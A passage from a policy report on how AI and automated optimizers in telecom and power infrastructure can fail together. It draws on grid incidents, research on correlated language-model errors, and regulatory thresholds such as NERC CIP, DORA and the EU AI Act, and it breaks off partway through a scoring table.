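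Suppose that 1,000 controllers each have a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one fails each day (1,000 × 0.001). If the failures are independent, ten or more controllers would fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. A hundred failing on one day would be practically impossible, with a probability that has more than 150 zeros after the decimal point.

Now suppose beta is 10%. The chance of a failure from the shared cause is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a day, so all 1,000 controllers fail together about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Each controller also has a 0.0009 chance a day of failing by itself, which makes an average of 0.9 failures a day across the group. The shared cause adds 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, so the average is still one a day.

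A regulator could not tell the two groups apart by their long-run average number of daily failures. Ten years of records would probably not help either, since there is a 69% chance that no mass failure would occur in that time. If none did, the group with the shared cause would look slightly better, with 0.9 failures a day instead of one.

A mistake made by every energy saver in a region would do much more damage than the same mistake made by one. If a single energy saver wrongly switches off a cell, a neighbouring cell can often carry the calls, but it can't if it has been switched off too.

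The 10% is an assumption, and real shared causes often affect only some units. The beta factor also leaves out cascades, in which one failure causes the next. Controllers can fail together because they run the same software, because different equipment responds the same way to one signal, or because they undo each other's changes.

### The same software everywhere

In 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software disrupted both O2 and SoftBank. The networks were on different continents, but they failed together because their software had the same flaw. This was a textbook common-cause failure, although it did not involve AI.

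Copies of an AI optimizer also share the same gaps in training. If the training data included no night when a stadium emptied at one in the morning, every copy might switch off the boosters around a full stadium.

An operator might try to keep controllers from failing together by buying models from different companies, or by having one company's model check another's. Most of the evidence on whether that works concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which differ a good deal from a typical energy-saving controller.

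Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they checked whether the two had given the same wrong answer. One set had 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, so wrong answers chosen at random would have matched a third of the time. Among the 71 models tested on that set, they matched 60% of the time. On another set, the wrong answers of 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

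Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Better models could therefore fail less often but fail together more often. With the 1,000 controllers, suppose that better training halves each one's daily chance of failing to 0.0005 but raises beta from 10% to 30%. The average falls to one failure every two days, but a mass failure comes about every 18 years instead of every 27.

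Taking a majority vote among several models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three companies' models, all since superseded, to estimate the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The contrast may be exaggerated, because an error about a yes-or-no event depends on the outcome as well as the forecaster's judgement. For example, two people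 who independently answer "50%" to every question will make identical errors.

Spiro also found that human forecasters had made mistakes on much the same topics as the models, even before ChatGPT's release. The comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests the models learned some of their mistakes from people. If so, putting human engineers back in charge would not remove every shared error.

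The best evidence for diversity comes from Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They measured how much 38 models had in common by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. If a compression program can shrink two models' answers much further together than separately, the answers share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou then gave the models ten other sets of questions, asking each question five times.

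After adjustment for chance, the most different pairs of models scored 48% lower for shared wrong answers than the most similar pairs, but they still shared more errors than chance would predict. Differences in what the answers meant barely helped predict shared errors, so a buyer could not judge two models' independence just by comparing the meaning of their answers.

None of these models was controlling anything. Exam questions also include wrong answers written to be tempting, and a phone network has no equivalent. The percentages therefore cannot serve as beta factors for optimizers, but they are good evidence against assuming that buying from two suppliers is enough to make failures independent.

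### Different equipment, one signal

Equipment from different makers can also fail together if it reacts in the same way to the same event. On 10 July 2024, the power grid in northern Virginia lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within moments. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced all of the loss to data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres were involved.

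At about 7 p.m. a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's automatic controls repeatedly cut the power and switched it back on, in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The voltage at nearby data centres dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds.

Many of the data centres had a control that counted such dips. Typically, if it counted three within a minute, it switched the building to backup power until a person switched it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts, or 84% of the total, left the grid at that point and did not return for hours.

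Utilities normally reconnect a line repeatedly after a fault, because many faults clear by themselves. Counting voltage dips is also a sensible way for a company to protect its computers. The trouble came from the combination of the two, which neither the utility nor any one data centre had designed.

The data centres had several types of backup system with controls from various manufacturers, but this variety gave little protection because so many used a similar counting rule. Variety protects a system when its parts react differently to the same disturbance, which Tieman and Markou call "response diversity", a term from ecology. Using different manufacturers does not ensure this.

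The grid coped that time. Voltage and frequency rose because power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off some equipment. NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

A much larger event followed two years later. On 22 July 2026, a wire came loose on another line in the same region, and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, describes it as the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced.

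This time there was also a cascade. About 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid first. According to PJM, that loss pushed up the voltage, and the high voltage caused data centres using about 1,100 more megawatts to leave about a minute later. These figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to slightly more than the total. PJM brought supply and demand back within the permitted limits in nine minutes.

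### How high voltage spread across Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also involved protective equipment reacting to a change in voltage, with far worse results. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts investigated and concluded that several factors combined to cause the collapse. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published their findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

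Most of them concerned reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work but affects voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Shortly after noon, power oscillated across the grid in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage.

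Just after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The voltage rose further. At 12:32:57, protective equipment near Granada disconnected a transformer because the voltage was too high, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in several provinces immediately after that.

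Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the plants still connected. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer near Granada tripped, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, no earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved such a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting generators.

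The generators' protective settings left little margin above the grid's permitted voltage. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some disconnected below the required voltage, or instantly, without a delay to let a brief spike pass. In an early analysis, EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, reported that most of the wind and solar plants on the main grid had similar settings, which would disconnect them about a second after the voltage rose 11% above normal.

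Small rooftop solar systems also switched themselves off as the voltage rose. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. The panel found that their combined disconnections contributed to the collapse, even though nobody would class one household's system as a danger to Spain.

Automation was partly to blame for these events, but so was the lack of it:

| Event | What happened automatically | What people did |
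|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2024 | The line reconnected repeatedly, and data centres moved to backup power | Operators lowered the voltage, and staff moved most of the demand back to the grid |
| Virginia, July 2026 | The line reconnected repeatedly, data centres left in two waves, and some equipment that raises voltage switched off | Operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage further |
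| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Generators disconnected, and emergency systems cut off customers | Operators damped the oscillations and switched the reactors that absorb reactive power |

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's available reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to decide to connect the rest and do the switching. The experts recommended automatic control of the reactors, so the blackout is evidence for some closed loops as well as against others. The automatic cutting of demand worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is already too high.

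The published accounts of the three events do not mention AI. Fixed limits and counting rules were enough to make the controllers fail together. AI optimizers could also react together to a shared signal, even one that isn't a fault. If 5,000 controllers, each running a 100-kilowatt pump, all learned to wait for the cheapest hour of the night, demand would jump by 500 megawatts when that hour arrived, roughly the output of a large power station. An assessor looking at any one controller would find nothing wrong, because each would be doing its job well.

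### Controllers that undo each other's changes

Two controllers can also interfere with each other while both are working properly. Some newer mobile networks follow open standards from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, that let an operator install control programs from different suppliers. One program may adjust a setting to save energy while another changes the same setting to increase download speeds.

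*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested such a conflict with a real radio and three phones. Every ten seconds, two programs each sent a decision on how to divide a base station's capacity between priority and ordinary users. One program favoured the priority users, and the other always split the capacity equally. Both used fixed formulas, not AI.

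With one phone in each group, both programs calculated a 50–50 split and the network was stable. When a third phone joined the priority group, the first program gave that group 58% of the capacity, while the second still gave it 50%. The programs began overwriting each other's allocations, and in one run a phone's download speed repeatedly more than doubled and then fell back.

In another ten runs, the controller hosting the programs always followed the first program when their instructions conflicted. This reduced the variation in speed by 78%, and the average speed rose slightly. The fix was simple once somebody knew about the conflict, but a test with only two phones would not have revealed it.

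A conflict over settings does not always matter much to users. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, ran an energy-saving program against one that maximises speed, in an emulated network with three users moving through central Rome. When each program ran alone, their settings differed by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the resulting speeds differed by only 0.23. When the two run together and act equally often, the network may swing back and forth, but if one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every five, the network usually runs on the faster one's settings.

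AI programs can conflict too. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) describes programs that learned by trial and error to control how a base station shares its capacity. Two of them tended to choose different methods for scheduling users' data, which put them in direct conflict.

Sharing a setting need not lead to a conflict, however. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, worked out when two programs can safely do so. Each program has a target and a tolerance, and acts only when the network strays outside that range. The two are compatible if the distance between their targets is no greater than the sum of their tolerances:

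|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

Suppose an energy saver has a target (r) of 23 megabits a second for total download speed and a speed program has a target of 33, each with a tolerance (δ) of 10. Any speed from 23 to 33 is within both tolerances, so neither program needs to change it.

Zolghadr and colleagues simulated a single cell with ten phones, 100 times for each pair of targets. Without an arbiter, the programs stayed almost entirely within their ranges when their targets were no more than 17 megabits apart. When the targets were 18 to 20 megabits apart, both programs still accepted a narrow range of speeds, but the actual speed missed the permitted ranges by an average of up to about 6%. None of the cell's six capacity settings produced a speed in that narrow shared range.

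To check pairs this way, someone must know each program's target and tolerance. The number of combinations also grows quickly as programs are added. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a catalogue of 17 control programs, which an operator could combine in more than 131,000 ways. Testing each combination under every kind of traffic would be impractical.

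They instead had language models choose the programs, then diagnose the conflict and try again if the network missed its targets. With one of the models they tested, diagnosis increased the number of successful cases by half. The method still detects some conflicts only after the programs are running. It also relies on a language model for coordination, so the research on shared errors matters more if many operators use similar models.

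These experiments were small and measured unstable or disappointing service, not lost emergency calls. They still show that testing programs separately is not enough. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked parts as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, but rival suppliers' products that happen to share a network have no common purpose to assess.

### Variety, staged updates and random delays

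Operators and suppliers can prevent many shared failures. If a supplier updates ten of the 1,000 controllers first and waits a week before updating the rest, a fault that appears within days affects only those ten. Staggering updates takes little effort and works whether the fault is in a script or an AI model.

Staging an update does not protect against a fault that is triggered later. The certificate in Ericsson's software would have expired on the same day no matter how slowly the company distributed it. Staging also fails if a later step is not staged, as when Cloudflare's gradual database change produced a file that went to every machine at once.

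Random delays keep many devices from all responding to a signal in the same second. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging. Drivers can override the delay.

If 100,000 chargers of seven kilowatts each started at once when a cheap night rate began, demand would jump by 700 megawatts. If the starts were spread evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by little more than one megawatt a second, which power stations can follow much more easily. The same rule would suit the 5,000 pumps, since reservoir pumping can be delayed by ten minutes.

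A delay does not correct a bad decision. If 1,000 energy savers wrongly decide to switch off their cells, all the cells will still be off ten minutes later, although an engineer who notices the first few dozen might stop the rest. Delays are also unsuitable for equipment that must react within milliseconds to avoid damage, but they could help when that equipment returns to normal. NERC advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how quickly those customers may reconnect, because 1,500 megawatts of demand coming back at once would also be a problem.

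For protective equipment, varying the limits may work better. Suppose the counting rule disconnected all of the 1,260 megawatts that left the Virginia grid at the third dip in 2024. If each data centre had instead picked a limit of three, four, five or six dips a minute at random, about a quarter of that demand would have left at the third dip and another quarter at the fourth. The rest would have stayed connected, because there were never more than four dips within one minute. The data centres with higher limits would have had to rely on their batteries for a few more dips.

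Varied limits help less in a cascade like Spain's, because the most sensitive plants would still disconnect first and raise the voltage for the others. The better remedy there is to make every plant tolerate a higher voltage for longer, and to have equipment that lowers the voltage quickly.

A supplier can stagger its own updates and build in random delays, and an AI regulator could require both. But even a supplier that met every high-risk duty for its own controller would not know what limits its competitors had chosen. The grid operator is better placed to find out. After the 2024 event, NERC recommended that grid operators require large customers to supply models of how their equipment reacts to disturbances. PJM reports that data centres were still outside NERC's binding reliability standards in August 2026, and that the first rules on which disturbances they must tolerate are due in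 2027.

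## Criteria that infrastructure regulators already use

Regulators of power grids, banks and other essential services already sort companies and equipment by what would happen if they failed. They wrote their tests with accidents and attacks in mind, and most of the tests apply whether or not the software is AI. The tests are examples of how to ask about the consequences of a failure in a way that a company can answer before one happens.

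The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but operators publish too few failure rates for anyone to estimate how likely an optimizer is to cause harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach to classification. Infrastructure regulators mostly work this way. They measure what people would lose if something failed, not how often it is likely to fail.

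Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which suppliers who measure the risk of their own products choose methods or adjust features to get a lower classification. A fixed numerical threshold leaves less room for this, but companies then know exactly how to stay just below it.

### Megawatts and fifteen minutes

NERC's *CIP-002-8* is the latest version of the standard that ranks computer systems on North America's high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US grid, approved it in March 2026. It is a cyber-security standard, but it ranks a system by what the system's "loss, compromise, or misuse" could do to the grid. The supplier's purpose for the system doesn't affect its rank, and a script and an AI system in the same position have the same rank.

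The rules cover a device only if its failure or misuse would affect grid equipment within 15 minutes. The owner then compares what the system serves with a list of thresholds and reviews the result at least every 15 months.

| Impact | Examples of systems with this rating |
|---|---|
| High | Systems in a control centre that balances at least 3,000 megawatts of generation |
| Medium | A shared system that could disrupt 1,500 megawatts at one power plant within 15 minutes |
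| Medium | Systems at substations that operate at 500 kilovolts or more |
| Medium | A common control system that can automatically cut off 300 megawatts of demand |
| Low | Every other system the standard covers |

Smaller substations get a medium rating if they connect to at least three others and score more than 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts scores 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts scores 1,300. A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines scores 2,800 and stays in the low tier, but a fifth line would move it up to medium. The points roughly measure a substation's reach, or how much of the grid runs through it.

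The 15-minute limit gives a measurable meaning to "direct", which the European Commission's draft guidelines leave undefined. A grid-imbalance forecast that planners use for the next day would probably not qualify, while a program that acts on the forecast and discharges batteries within seconds might. Because people usually take longer than 15 minutes to act, the limit tends to separate closed loops from advisory systems without mentioning autonomy. It is weaker at catching harm that builds slowly. An optimizer that lets a hydroelectric reservoir run a little lower every night could leave a region short of power after a month, although no single decision would have had much effect within 15 minutes.

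The 300-megawatt threshold is the closest of these criteria to a rule about autonomous control. It covers systems that cut off customers in an emergency to save the rest of the grid, but only if they act "without human operator initiation". The threshold is a fifth of the one for power plants, plausibly because nobody would have time to stop a mistaken command. These are protective systems, not optimizers, but the criterion considers both how much power they can cut off and whether they act without an operator.

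NERC's ratings cover indirect harm, because a loss of supply counts even if no equipment breaks. They cover correlated failure only within one company. If a generating company runs ten plants of 200 megawatts from a single control centre, the centre controls 2,000 megawatts and has at least a medium rating, although each plant alone would be rated low. If ten companies each run one such plant with the same software, the ratings do not combine their megawatts. The standard applies only to listed kinds of grid company, which do not include firms that only supply software.

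A plant owner can also stay below the 1,500-megawatt threshold by dividing its control systems. A single system controlling two 800-megawatt generators could disrupt 1,600 megawatts and would be rated medium. With a separate system for each generator, neither system reaches the threshold, and both can be rated low. This is legal, and a request to NERC about an earlier version of the standard describes such segmentation as a more efficient way to allocate resources.

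Dividing the systems often makes the plant safer too, because a fault in one then stops only one generator. That benefit disappears if both systems run the same software and install the same bad update at the same time. Under the threshold, an owner benefits from having separate systems whether or not the same fault could disable both.

### Why small sites received more duties

Before the three tiers existed, each grid company used its own method to decide which of its assets were critical, and the rest fell outside the rules. FERC, the US regulator, approved the tiers in 2013 and described them as a new method based on a system's impact on the grid. The change brought millions of devices under some form of protection, most of them in the low tier.

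In December 2020, investigators revealed that attackers had compromised Orion, a widely used network-management program from SolarWinds. The attack showed that compromising one product could give attackers access to many networks at once. In February 2021, NERC's board ordered a review of the low tier.

NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) concluded that individual low-impact systems are "truly low impact", because engineers design the grid to withstand the loss of any single asset. Most of the power plants in the tier produce less than 500 megawatts. But the report also concluded that an attacker who controlled many of these sites could disrupt an entire interconnection, one of North America's large synchronised grids. For example, eight 400-megawatt plants together produce 3,200 megawatts, which is more than the threshold for a high-impact control centre.

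The team recommended leaving the ratings alone and adding a few protections to the low tier. Companies would have to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. Lowering the thresholds instead would have moved many small sites into the medium tier, with all its duties.

NERC put these protections into a new standard, CIP-003-11, which FERC approved on 19 March 2026. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) justifies the approval by citing the risk of a coordinated attack on low-impact facilities, "the aggregate impact of which could be much greater". The order took effect on 26 May.

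The order also estimates what it costs to extend duties to a low tier, a kind of figure the European debate lacks. FERC expects all 1,673 companies under the grid security standards to have more paperwork, and it estimates the total cost for each of the 406 small ones at about $34,000. American electricity associations supported the standard. The AI Act's high-risk duties are far broader, so the figure is no guide to their cost, but it does show that regulators have options between full duties and none.

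Two members of the public objected that the new standard was too weak. Tammer Haddad argued that detecting an intruder achieves little if the company has no duty to respond. Michael Ravnitzky argued that attackers could move from a poorly defended site to an important one. FERC answered that companies must already have response plans for low-impact systems and that NERC was working on further guidance. Everyone who commented, including the industry, accepted that coordinated attacks on small sites endanger the wider grid.

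The argument for assessing small sites together also applies to optimizers, because a supplier's faulty update can reach hundreds of them just as an attacker can. But the new controls would let the update through, because the supplier's engineer would log in with a valid password and send nothing that looked malicious. NERC's main supply-chain standards are more relevant to this problem, but they cover only medium- and high-impact systems. For low-impact systems, the review team proposed a guideline on purchasing.

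The review team aimed most of the new duties at sites with outside network connections, so an owner can avoid those duties by cutting the connections. That would usually improve security. But an owner whose optimizer runs in a supplier's cloud can hardly do this, and a mistake at such a site can spread furthest.

### Six criteria for a critical operator

In the EU, governments decide which operators are critical entities, and Article 7 of the Critical Entities Resilience Directive tells them what to consider. The question is whether an incident at the operator would significantly disrupt an essential service. A government has to take into account:

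- the number of people who rely on the service;
- how far other sectors depend on it;
- how severely, and for how long, an incident could affect the economy, the environment, public safety or people's health;
- the operator's market share;
- the area an incident could affect, including how isolated it is;
- the operator's importance in keeping the service going, given the alternatives.

The directive contains no formula for combining its criteria. For example, one water company might supply 4,000 people on an island with no other source, while another supplies 400,000 people in a city and can draw on a neighbour's reservoirs. The city company ranks higher by number of users, but the island company ranks higher by isolation and lack of alternatives. A government may designate either company, both or neither. It can also set its own thresholds, provided that it reports them to the European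 Commission, so companies of the same size may have a different status in different countries.

Article 7 covers indirect harm more fully than any other test discussed here. It includes effects on public safety and health, whether the danger comes from a burst pipe or a loss of water supply. It also gives mountainous areas as an example of isolation, which would help a regulator recognise the danger of losing the only transmitter in a valley.

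These criteria already influence the AI Act, because the Commission's draft limits the high-risk class for infrastructure to systems intended for critical entities. Governments consider the consequences of losing a service when they select those entities, but the Commission largely disregards those consequences when it decides which of an entity's AI systems are high-risk. The same six questions would also work for the software. For a pump controller, an assessor could ask how many people would lose their water if it made its worst mistake, how long repairs would take and what else those people could drink.

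Article 7 is much weaker on correlated failure because it assesses one operator at a time. Twenty small water companies might each fall below a government's threshold, even if they all use the same pump controller and together supply a million people. Article 7 does count the effect of one operator's failure on other sectors, so a government would consider the hospitals and phone masts that lose power in a blackout.

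The criterion on alternatives can hide a shared cause of failure, because two phone companies can count as alternatives to each other even if both run the same optimizer.

An operator has less room for risk hacking here than a supplier under a test of intended purpose, because the government makes the decision. The operator could still split into regional subsidiaries with fewer users each, or exaggerate how easily customers could switch. A government that assessed each legal entity separately would miss the split, even if all the subsidiaries shared one control room.

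### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Financial regulators have a test for shared suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of 2022, the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector and then oversee it directly, even though it is not a bank.

Under Article 31 of DORA, the supervisors consider how a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services, given the number of its financial customers and the value of their assets. They also consider how many systemically important banks depend on the supplier, and whether customers rely on it for critical or important functions. Finally, they assess how hard the supplier would be to replace, based on whether real alternatives exist and how much time, money and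 risk switching would involve.

This test catches correlated failure through a common supplier, even one that customers cannot see. Suppose 40 banks buy payment software from ten companies, all of which rent their servers from the same cloud provider. Each bank might think its choice was independent of the others'. DORA counts reliance through subcontractors, and banks must keep registers of their technology contracts and make them available to the authorities, so a supervisor can discover that they all depend on one provider. In November 2025 the supervisors designated their first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon's cloud business.

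A telecom regulator with similar registers could find out whether two rival phone networks use the same energy-saving optimizer. DORA wouldn't help, because it measures dependence within finance. A company whose optimizer ran half of Europe's mobile networks would not be critical under DORA unless financial companies also relied on it heavily enough. Indirect harm counts only if it disrupts financial services, so a failed emergency call would not count.

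The criterion on replacement works well when a supplier goes bankrupt and customers have to move to another one over months. It is less informative about a bad update, which does its damage in the first few hours, before anyone could switch. A market with five interchangeable suppliers would also look safe on this criterion even if all five had trained their models on similar data. Research on language models suggests that such models could share many of the same errors.

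Splitting a company into smaller ones does not avoid designation, because designation under Article 31 is based on the services of the whole corporate group. The test is weaker where it relies on customers to judge what is critical. If banks record a tool as a convenience rather than as support for an important function, its supplier appears less significant than it is. An optimizer's supplier would have a strong incentive to encourage that description, much as it would under the Commission's test of intended purpose.

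### Britain's 300-megawatt line

Britain plans to regulate companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand, for example by shifting the charging of electric cars to cheaper hours. Such a company can change the balance of the whole grid even if it owns no power stations or cables. According to the UK government's *Large load controllers*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, no cyber-security law yet applies to this activity.

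The planned threshold is 300 megawatts of "potential" control, which is the total capacity that manufacturers state for all the smart appliances a company can control, whether or not they are in use. About 43,000 home chargers of seven kilowatts each would reach it. A company with 50,000 such chargers would exceed it, at 350 megawatts, even when only 4,000 cars were charging and it controlled 28 megawatts in practice.

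Counting potential control is sensible, because the danger comes from everything a company controls responding at once. The government illustrates this with a hypothetical company that manages 500 megawatts. Malware disables its control systems on a day when the grid is already under strain, and demand suddenly drops across the country, triggering an automatic service that rebalances supply and demand. A bad decision by the company's own optimizer could cause the same drop.

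The British test is the most direct measure of an optimizer's reach among these tests. It covers correlated failure among thousands of individually harmless devices, as long as one company controls them. It also covers indirect harm, because it addresses the stability of the electricity supply rather than damage to individual chargers.

The planned rule does not cover devices that act together without a common controller, as the data centres in Virginia did in July 2024. It also covers only "energy smart appliances", so a water utility's pumps might not count, however many megawatts they use.

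Two companies with 290 megawatts each would both be exempt, even if they used the same software and responded to the same price. The plan partly closes this gap by including intermediaries that can modify or process control signals on a load controller's behalf, which could bring a shared software platform under the rules. But it is unclear from the policy paper whether a platform that serves several small controllers has to add their loads together. If it doesn't, a large business could avoid the rules by dividing its customers among affiliates. A company might also stop sending commands and publish a price instead, leaving each charger to respond. It could then argue that it controlled nothing, although the chargers would still start together.

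The threshold is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would also affect suppliers and data centres. According to a summary from the RPC, the committee that scrutinises the British government's estimates of regulatory costs, the bill would create a power to designate "critical suppliers", similar to DORA's rules for finance but broader. Data centres would come into scope at one megawatt of capacity, but "enterprise" data centres, which a business runs for its own use, would come into scope only at ten. This difference is another simple way to allow for reach, because a failure at a shared data centre affects other companies as well as its owner.

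The bill had not become law by early August 2026, when Perez (2026), in *What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill means in practice*, advised companies to start preparing before it "finally lands". The load-control rules also need secondary legislation after the bill passes, and CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* expected a consultation on implementation in the summer or autumn. The government is considering a transitional period. The 300-megawatt threshold therefore still appears to be a plan in late 2026 and is unlikely to bind any company before 2027.

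### The AI Act's own systemic-risk category

The AI Act's systemic-risk class covers only general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a model's reach or harmful effects must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". An energy-saving optimizer that a supplier sells to operators across Europe could fit much of this description.

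Article 51 determines which models belong in the class, mainly by capability. A general-purpose model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include how many businesses and individuals use the model.

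A typical network controller falls far below the computing threshold. Training a model takes roughly six operations per adjustable value for each example it learns from. A controller with a million such values and a billion traffic readings would therefore need about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, more than a billion times below the threshold. The Commission could not designate it for its reach either, because a model that only decides when cells should sleep is not general-purpose. The category therefore covers correlated and indirect harm in principle, but not when a narrow controller causes it.

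An operator might instead use a large language model to coordinate its controllers, and that model could belong to the class. Its developer would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these developers, as Hacker and colleagues describe it, specifies four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer also has to consider other dangers to public safety, so it could examine the risk of a phone outage, but the code gives it little reason to start with that risk.

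A developer can stay below the threshold by training with slightly less computing power, and more efficient methods keep making that easier. An unchanged model can also drop out of the class, because the test compares it with the most advanced models of the day. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". A controller's danger to the public depends on what it is connected to, so the danger does not shrink when another company releases a more advanced model.

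The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, uses a simpler measure of reach. A platform or search engine has extra duties once it averages at least 45 million users a month in the EU, however advanced its technology is. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A similar measure for an energy saver might be the number of people who live where it can switch off the signal. But that count would rank a city with overlapping networks above a valley with one mast.

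Hacker and colleagues recommend that lawmakers separate two decisions that the AI Act combines: what counts as a systemic risk, and which developers have duties because of it. Lawmakers can have good reasons to exempt some systems, such as sparing small companies the cost or setting a clear threshold. If they exempted a widely used network controller for those reasons, they would have to defend the exemption as a choice about costs, and could no longer imply that only the most advanced models can cause widespread harm.

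## Testing possible criteria on real and invented cases

Lawmakers who wanted to decide which optimizers are dangerous, and only then what duties to impose, would need a test for narrow software in any sector. The thresholds for power grids, banks and online platforms each cover part of the problem. Together with what went wrong in past outages, they suggest five questions:

1. Does the software act, or does it advise a person who acts?
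2. How far can one change reach before someone stops it?
3. Which services depend on what the software controls?
4. How fast can people undo a change, and can they do it by a path the optimizer does not control?
5. How many operators use the same software?

### Making the questions answerable

An optimizer that needs human approval is advisory only if the person approving its recommendations has time to think about them. An engineer who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour night has 72 seconds for each. An assessor could insert deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the engineer rejects. If nearly all get through, the software is in practice acting autonomously.

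Reach is harder to measure, because the number of people left without service is a better guide to danger than the number the software could affect. Suppose energy-saving software can switch off mobile cells in a city of a million people, where a rival network covers every street, and in 600 villages of 500 people each, where its operator has the only transmitter. The software could affect 1.3 million people, most of them in the city, but only the 300,000 villagers would have no signal left.

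The answer to the fifth question can change that figure. If the rival network runs the same software and both install a faulty update on the same night, the city loses its alternative and the count rises to 1.3 million. An assessor would therefore have to calculate reach twice, first assuming that other networks keep working and then assuming that every copy of the software fails at once.

A phone company knows that its cells carry emergency calls, but a cloud company often does not know what its customers do with a database and would have to ask them before answering the third question. To answer the fourth, an operator could run a drill in which staff disconnect the optimizer and restore the earlier settings by another route. Rogers's engineers would have failed such a drill in 2022 because their remote access depended on the network they had to repair.

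If an assessor combined the answers by adding up points, a good answer to one question could hide a bad answer to another. It seems safer to treat the first and third questions as requirements, so that the heavy duties apply only if the software acts by itself and can interrupt a service people need for their safety. The other three questions would then determine whether a mistake could affect enough people, for long enough, to justify those duties. A regulator might set the threshold at 10,000 people without a signal for 15 minutes, but there is too little evidence on outages to show that this is the right threshold.

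### A score for each decision

Sharma adds up points to score individual decisions rather than whole products. The score has six criteria, two of which are weighted 1.5 times. A total of 0 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high, and 13 or more critical.

The table applies the criterion to two decisions. In Sharma's example, energy-saving software switches off an idle cell that provides an area's only emergency coverage. In the second example, which is invented, the software reduces the transmission power of an ordinary cell and can reverse the change immediately.

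| Criterion | Points | Weight | Only emergency cell | Ordinary cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the action | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 (reading data) to 4 (shutdown) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Most critical service affected | 1 (simple sensors) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
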